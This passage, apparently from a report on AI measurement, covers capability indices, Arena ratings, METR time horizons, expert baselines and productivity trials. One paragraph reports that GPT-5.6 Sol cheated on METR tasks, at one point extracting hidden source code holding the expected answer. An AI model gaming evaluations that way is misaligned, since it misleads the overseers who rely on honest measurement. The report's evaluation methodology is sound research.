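| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 |
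| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 |

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was 7 points behind Opus 4.8 in May and 13 points behind in June, although neither model had changed. Opus 4.7 had scored 57 under version 4.0, so someone who compared that with Opus 4.8's 56 under the new version would have concluded that the newer model was worse.

Raschka therefore records the index version and the date with every score. After the index moved to version 5.0, only 15 of the 110 models in his collection had a new total. Such changes affect ECI less, because old tests stay in the fit and connect old models to new ones.

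### Ratings from pairwise votes

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, needs no answer key. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then looks for ratings that fit all the votes. If the models' ratings are *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−(*R*<sub>A</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>).

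A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 means winning 91%. Win rate follows the same S-shaped curve that ECI uses, with an opposing model in place of the benchmark. The rating can't saturate in the usual way, because there is no maximum score and visitors keep bringing new questions.

Votes measure what people prefer, though, and people can't always tell which answer is right. Long and neatly formatted answers tend to win, so Arena developed a correction for style. The ratings are also hard to combine with test scores. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis includes a rating based on comparisons judged by AI models, which it converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25%, and with a weight of 15% it adds 3.75 points to the index.

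The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's contests, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. Companies can use this data to train models for the kind of question Arena's visitors ask. In one experiment, training on it more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test.

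Arena's operators replied that private testing was open to every developer under a published policy. They also said the training experiment had used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge, not Arena's human voters. They added that new votes after a model's release soon correct a rating that was too high by luck.

The last point answers part of the criticism well. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest-rated one will look about 20 points too good, and fresh votes will remove that advantage. But fresh votes can't correct for a version that suits Arena's voters and differs from the released model. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental Llama 4 model that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

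### How much one number leaves out

ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this assumption as false but useful. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, the paper's predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores.

The errors in those predictions followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The companies were probably concentrating on different abilities, and a single scale averages over those differences.

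Individual models can be much further off. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, and a general model, Falcon-40B, both had an ECI of about 104. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the Qwen model scored 66% and Falcon-40B scored 25%. The gap could be due to specialised training, leaked questions or both, and we can't tell which from the index.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for fields such as maths and software engineering. If a model has a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160, it performs on maths tests as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

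In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding dimensions improves predictions. They collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions and compared how well two fits predicted a model's scores on 112 tasks left out of the sample. One was a standard fit with a single ability, and the other had one general ability and three more. The four-ability fit was more accurate, with an average error below 7 percentage points after only 16 questions.

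But when the researchers picked the most informative questions in advance, the fit with one ability did about as well as the fit with several until the sample reached 32 questions. The general ability evidently provides most of the information, and the others help once there is enough data to estimate them. That is a point in ECI's favour, since many models have only a handful of scores. However, the main analysis left out reasoning models, whose abilities may be more uneven.

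The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Developers may also publish only their best scores. Epoch AI limits the effect of this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

Anthropic's internal version of the index, AECI, uses the same kind of fit, but most of its hundreds of benchmarks are private. Its data covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data. Few tests and models appear in both the private and the public data, so the link between them is weak, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI with the public index. A 20-point gap between two models on AECI could be noticeably larger or smaller on the public index.

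### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, so going from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as going from 100 to 110. Ratios between scores aren't meaningful, however, so although GPT-5's score of 150 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, it doesn't follow that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

The formula guarantees only that a ten-point gain always multiplies a model's ratio of successes to failures on a given benchmark by the same factor, which follows from the choice of curve. If someone doubled the length of the scale above 150 and changed the shape of the curve to match, it would fit the same scores equally well. The scores are therefore enough to rank models and, under the chosen curve, to show which gaps are larger, but not to prove that equal gaps represent equal amounts of ability.

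Other measures don't rise linearly with ECI either. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. A five-point gain could mean going from one-minute to two-minute tasks or from ten-hour to twenty-hour tasks, and most employers would care more about the second.

Treating the scale's steps as equal is a reasonable convention for comparing speeds over a few years, because most models in that period lie on a well-measured part of the scale. But it is a poor basis for judging how much a further 20 points would be worth.

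### Gaps in months

Because points are so abstract, analysts often convert a gap into time, usually by asking how long ago the leading models first reached the follower's current level.

The measured gap between open and closed models can be unstable, as Epoch AI's 2025 data shows for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025 with an ECI of 138.0. The first closed model to score higher was OpenAI's o1, which had come out 34 days earlier with 140.8, so DeepSeek was about a month behind. If R1 had scored 1.3 points lower, it would have been below o1-mini, which had reached 136.8 in September 2024, and the gap would have been more than four months. By May 2025 DeepSeek had improved R1 to 139.7, but the gap had grown to more than five months because o1 was still the first closed model above it.

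Dividing the gap in points by the leaders' average rate of improvement avoids these leaps. In January 2025, R1 was 2.8 points behind o1, or about two and a half months at 13 points a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used the same approach to compare companies. Its top ten models, from several companies, were within 0.2 units of one another, or a little over four months at 0.55 units a year.

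The two most recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones differ by about a factor of two. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to calculate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

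Both figures can be right, because Raschka's covers a broad mix of work and Epoch AI's covers one field, in which open-weight developers may be weaker or less interested. Their dates also differ, and a single release in between can change the gap. A business choosing a general assistant should use the three-month figure, while a government worried about hackers downloading a powerful model should plan for a gap of six or seven months.

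Estimates of such gaps may be too low. Epoch AI cites some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than others do, which would raise the models' scores more than their abilities. The estimates also leave out the stronger models that the leading companies haven't released.

A gap in months also depends on how fast the leading companies improve. If they went from gaining 13 points a year to gaining 26, rivals who stayed ten points behind would go from being about nine months behind to less than five, even though the gap in points hadn't changed.

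### Has progress accelerated?

Researchers can look for an acceleration in capability by fitting a line with one bend and comparing its two slopes, as METR did for pretraining loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested this method on simulated data. When progress doubled in speed and the noise was moderate, the method usually detected the acceleration within two or three months.

But it also raised many false alarms. When the simulated progress didn't accelerate, the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Suppose someone applies it to 100 periods, ten of which contain a real acceleration, and it catches all ten. It will also raise about 34 false alarms among the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be real. The method is useful for deciding when to look more closely, but a positive result needs support from other evidence.

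On real data, the method found a change in the rate of progress in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterward. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the threshold of 2 for reporting an acceleration. Reasoning models, which first appeared later that year, probably caused much of the speedup. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models.

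Anthropic ran a similar test in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. The slope of AECI had increased by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the company placed the bend. The model was about 5.8 points above the earlier trend of roughly 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a larger figure in its title, but its opening paragraphs describe half a year's normal progress in two months.

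The wide range of ratios reflects how little data there was. The trend uses only the few Anthropic models that set a new record, so a single model can determine the result. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left a large margin of error. Anthropic says another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

Even a real bend in a trend doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic investigated whether its own AI systems had doubled the speed of its research and concluded that they hadn't. In interviews, the people behind the main advances said that AI hadn't helped them significantly. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the speed of overall progress, because research also needs computation. The interviews are the most direct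 evidence, but the public can't check them because Anthropic has shared further details of the advances only with external reviewers.

Anthropic's next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the old trend, within the margin of error. Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview and never advanced the frontier, so its score is only weak evidence that the frontier's acceleration was a single jump.

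## Measuring AI against human time and skill

Few people know what a 20-point gain on ECI would mean for their work. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model may need much less time, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

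### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time people need for each task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults. Each task has to be a single coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

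A model then attempts each task six times, and METR records the successes. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, like the one behind ECI, to the success rate and the logarithm of human time:

expected success rate = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(log<sub>2</sub> *H* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)</sup>).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *β* is the slope of the curve and *H* is the 50% horizon. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten to twenty.

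Suppose a model makes 50 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Human time | Successes out of 50 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 47 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 40 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 25 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 10 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 6% |

A curve with a slope of 0.7 fits these invented results almost perfectly. It crosses 50% at one hour, which is the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes, the 90% horizon is about 7 minutes, and the 99% horizon is about 40 seconds.

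Real models show a similar drop. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. One possible reason is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. If the chance of failure were the same for every minute of human time, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for this model.

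METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. A company that can't tolerate failures therefore has to extrapolate from the horizons at lower success rates.

### From one hour to a working week

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Their 170 tasks came from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of 66 new, shorter tasks. METR says the professionals it times have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The study found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

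In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The long-run doubling time hardly changed, at 196 days. But models were improving so quickly that the new suite was soon too easy as well:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | – |
| o3 | About 110 minutes | – |
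| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The range for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026, METR warned that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

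Cheating made the measurements even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such runs.

METR published a new suite on 20 November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

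The increase from o3's 110 minutes to 40 hours is about four and a half doublings. METR added o3 to its chart in April 2025, 19 months before the new results, so each doubling took a little over four months. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the same increase would have taken about 31 months. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different suites.

The new suite includes much longer tasks, so the old 16-hour limit no longer applies. However, most of its human times are estimates. The previous suite had the same weakness, as METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If experts who estimate "a week" are typically wrong by a factor of two, a horizon of a week could be two and a half days or two weeks, however many tasks the suite contains.

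### How much the horizon depends on METR's choices

*A few long tasks can have a large effect.* *How to game the METR plot* objects that a model could raise its horizon by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting, and that much of the result follows from the assumed curve. Suppose a second model has the same results as the invented model, except that it succeeds in 13 of the 50 attempts at 16-hour tasks instead of 3. Refitting the curve raises the 50% horizon from 60 minutes to 84 but lowers the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to 12. The 80% horizon falls, even though the second model did no worse on any task, because the extra successes make the whole curve flatter.

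Technical choices matter more now that few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less.

Still, the recent growth is not just noise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, but points out that the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

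METR's contractors have never seen the code before, whereas an employee may have worked on it for years. METR acknowledges that its times are therefore probably too long for an expert in an ordinary job, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. If experienced employees were always four times as fast, every horizon would be a quarter as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

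*METR excludes failed attempts from its estimates of how long tasks take people.* Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR would time the task at about 2.4 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful attempts. The third attempt suggests that some people need more than eight hours, and counting it as eight would raise the mean to 3.6. But some people give up for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so counting every failure this way could make the estimate too high.

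*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to see how much such choices matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

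This is good evidence for the trend, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and the true horizons grew faster than METR's chart shows.

Much real work can't be scored by a program, unlike most of METR's original tasks. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

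The November update therefore includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below" it. The update has few tasks that require judgment, so it is hard to tell how quickly models are improving at them.

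*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks from their own research. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam extrapolates from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

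Naam calculated the longer horizons in his comparison from ECI scores, so they aren't METR measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible whatever their length, a model would have to solve 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. The invented model's 80% horizon would then fall from 15 minutes to four. But even a fourfold error would explain only part of a 33-fold gap, so companies shouldn't expect METR's horizons to apply to their own work.

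*The result depends on the mix of tasks.* Models fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, yet take almost no time on other jobs that take people a very long time. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but from very different starting points, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Even within METR's suite, human time is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

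*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty increased roughly as METR assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid doubling may only mean that models' horizons were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

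Using a different mix of tasks usually requires timing more people, which is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from model performance instead. This would make it easier to cover new fields, but it could overestimate human times for tasks that are easy for people but hard for models. A direct comparison with people would be most informative on those tasks.

### Choosing the people to compare with

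A *human baseline* is the result people get under stated conditions on the same test as the AI. METR's contractors generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Giving the contractors less information or fewer tools would make the AI look better, as would testing people who have no reason to try hard. The right people to test depend on the claim. The average adult couldn't complete most of METR's tasks, so beating the average adult would be little evidence of whether a model can replace a programmer.

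A perfect score isn't a realistic standard when people disagree about the right answer. Anthropic built TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, to test whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model in the original test agreed 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 points either way, so the model was clearly behind the researchers and may have been no better than chance.

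The choice between a typical expert and the best one can reverse the conclusion. Suppose three experts and a model try to reach the same result, and the model needs 16 hours on a graphics chip:

| Comparison | Chip time the person needs | Model's efficiency relative to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert | 10 hours | 0.6 |
| Middle expert | 20 hours | 1.25 |
| Slowest expert | 40 hours | 2.5 |

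This model beats most of the experts but is much less efficient than the best one, so a developer and a critic could each truthfully cite a different comparison.

### What it means to beat the experts on TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) used the best-expert standard to measure how well models design experiments. Its eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The tested model only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip and last up to 120 hours.

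The 24 human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. All had research experience directly related to their task, and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done with that help.

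At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. To compare a model with the expert, the researchers took the lower of the two final scores and calculated how much computation each had needed to reach it. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation and the model needed 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

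The comparison favored the people because it set their best attempt at each task against the models' average over six attempts. The best of several attempts is harder to beat than a typical one, which is also why pass@3 is higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Opus 5.5 would have had a larger lead over the typical expert.

The 24 recruits probably didn't include the world's best person at every task, so a different group could have set a higher standard. The baseline combines the best attempts at eight tasks, so it doesn't represent any one researcher. The model also didn't have to choose which problems to work on, which is an important part of a researcher's job. The result therefore supports the claim that Opus 5.5 used experiments more efficiently than strong experts on these tasks, but not that it is a better researcher than any human.

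A model's lead over human experts can be measured by how quickly it matches their score or by how much better its final score is. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 1.00 after 40 hours, while a model gets there in 20 hours and finishes at 1.05. The model is twice as efficient, but its final result is only 5% better. The two measures also show different trends. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

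Equal computation also doesn't mean equal cost. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and chip time, while a human attempt cost $9,123, mostly because Jaffe and Sherburn valued the experts' time at $119 an hour. About 32 attempts by Opus 5.5 would cost as much as one by a person, and the study doesn't measure how good the best of those 32 would be.

People still did some things better. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The AI model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake chance variation for improvement. Neither the people nor the models were very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify the official submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the research literature.

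The tasks also have fast, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. In a smaller test on four tasks, the researchers hid the scoring method from an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, and its compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The human baseline came from experts who could see their scores, so even a real drop wouldn't show that the model did worse than people who couldn't see theirs.

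## From test scores to performance in real work

A model can beat experts on a test and still save a company no time. The test may leave out the hard parts of the job or give credit for work that a manager would reject. The workplace may depend on knowledge that nobody wrote down, and the people using the model may not know when to trust it. The evidence may also come from an outdated model. Researchers have to study real work to find out how well scores predict results in use, and the closer they get to it, the slower and more expensive the research becomes.

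### Tests built from real jobs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of office and professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. The benchmark covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Another professional from the same occupation compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls it a tie.

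In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons and GPT-5 38.8%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

These percentages don't translate directly into time saved, because someone has to check the model's work. In the published set of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the model's work is worse than an expert's. If the model wins or ties a share *w* of the time, the expected time in minutes is

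109 + (1 − *w*) × 404.

| Model | Wins or ties | Expected time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 404 minutes | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 356 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 227 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 178 minutes | 2.3 |

A model that won or tied less than 27% of the time would waste the professional's time. This may be why scores can climb for years before people notice any benefit, and why the benefit they then notice is large. But the calculation is optimistic because it assumes the reviewer catches every bad result. GDPval also supplies the instructions and files for each task, while in an actual job it can take days to find out what the client wants.

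*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, including video animation, architecture and game development. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%.

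GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index in the same autumn. Most of that gap comes from differences between the tests. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects were about four times as long on average, and many required sound, video or 3D models, whereas GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides. A law firm would learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio more from the Remote Labor Index. The agents in the first round of the Remote Labor Index are now more than a year old, so the 2.5% score is a poor guide to what current agents can do.

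Both benchmarks still test whole tasks that somebody else has defined. Epoch AI reports that people who use AI at work mostly use it for only part of a task. It also cites Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, as a more realistic kind of test. One café can't give a success rate, but it includes the parts of a business that a benchmark designer might not think of.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

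In a METR study, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. After adjusting for how strict the maintainers were, METR found that about half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests weren't good enough to merge. Some broke other code or didn't really fix the problem, while others worked but fell short of the project's standards.

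The adjustment matters because the maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. If they approved 34% of a model's changes, the model would be doing half as well as people whose work was good enough in practice, even though the maintainers rejected about two-thirds of its changes.

METR (2025) found a wider gap when it ran an agent on a small set of tasks from its trial of software developers. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

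These gaps arise because the automatic grader checks less than an employer wants. They don't measure what the models could do at their best. The agents in the maintainer study couldn't read comments on a rejected change and try again, as a human developer would. A developer could also tell the agent about the project's standards beforehand. But anyone who takes a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified to mean that the model can do 80% of their bug fixes should expect a good deal of extra work.

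### Randomised trials

A company mainly wants to know how much more its people get done with AI. It can measure this with a *randomised trial*, in which chance decides who is allowed to use AI, or on which tasks. It can't find out by comparing employees who choose to use AI with those who don't, because the keenest users may have been faster anyway.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025 and described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

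Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had saved them 20%.

The result is consistent with the models' benchmark scores, though it surprised many people because those scores were good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons imply that it would succeed on about a third of two-hour tasks, and the tasks in the trial took about two hours on average. Those horizons are based on how long tasks take people new to the code, so tasks that take two hours for someone with five years' experience are probably harder. A developer who tries AI on such tasks, reviews the output and then discards most of it can easily lose time.

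The setting and the users probably contributed as well. The projects were large and old, with strict standards, and the developers knew them very well, so the AI could add little to what they knew. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor before. The trial is therefore strong evidence about experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code, but much weaker evidence about a beginner writing a new program.

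METR began a second trial in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. But METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that risk.

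Holding back tasks that AI speeds up makes the measured time saving too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of those five tasks out of the trial, AI speeds up only two of the remaining seven, and the measured saving is 14%.

The first trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant admits to withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. The developer also submitted neatly defined tasks instead of large, open-ended ones, on which AI might have helped more, and warned that continuing to cite the result even three months later would be a mistake.

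Another problem is that trials can miss an effect when hardly anyone succeeds. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed a core set of laboratory tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few people succeeding, only an enormous effect would have been.

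The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. For growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis of all the tasks together estimated that the AI group was about 1.4 times as likely as the other group to succeed on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

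Written tests had suggested a bigger effect. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from the users and the setting. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand, whereas the test questions already describe the problem and require only an answer.

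All these trials describe older models, because researchers have to recruit people, wait for them to do weeks of work and then analyse the results. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. Time horizons double about every four months, so they had gone through about one and a half doublings by then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now about five doublings behind the leading models. A negative result from 2025 can still show which obstacles matter, such as the effort of checking the output, but it doesn't measure how much today's models help.

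These trials also can't show whether more capable models help more at work, because each compares people using one generation of models with people working without AI. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tested this by randomly assigning about 300 professional translators to work with 13 language models of differing capability. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, the translators finished their tasks about 12% faster. Better models therefore helped more, at least with translation, where the tasks were short and clearly defined. The benefit could be much larger or smaller in a job like maintaining a large codebase.

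### Research speed inside AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own models, and they have many more records than an outside researcher could collect. But the figures they publish measure several different things.

Suppose an engineer's project used to take 40 hours, with 16 spent writing code and 24 spent choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting them. AI now writes 80% of the code. Writing takes the engineer 4 hours and checking the AI's code takes another 4, so the project takes 32 hours and the engineer is 1.25 times as fast. If researchers' labour and experimental computation are equally important for finding better methods, and computation stays the same, methods improve by the square root of 1.25, or 1.12 times as fast. If better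 methods account for half of all progress, and larger training runs account for the other half and continue at the same pace, total progress is only about 6% faster, even though AI writes 80% of the code.

Anthropic's figures cover the whole range:

| Quantity | Figure | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | A routine line counts as much as a crucial one |
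| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | AI makes it easy to produce long or unimportant code |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | About 4 times in April 2026 and about 12 times by November | People misjudge their speed and do extra tasks of little value |
| Growth of AECI scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate | The result depends on the benchmarks and the baseline |

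The code share comes from Winsome Marketing's summary of Anthropic's report. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

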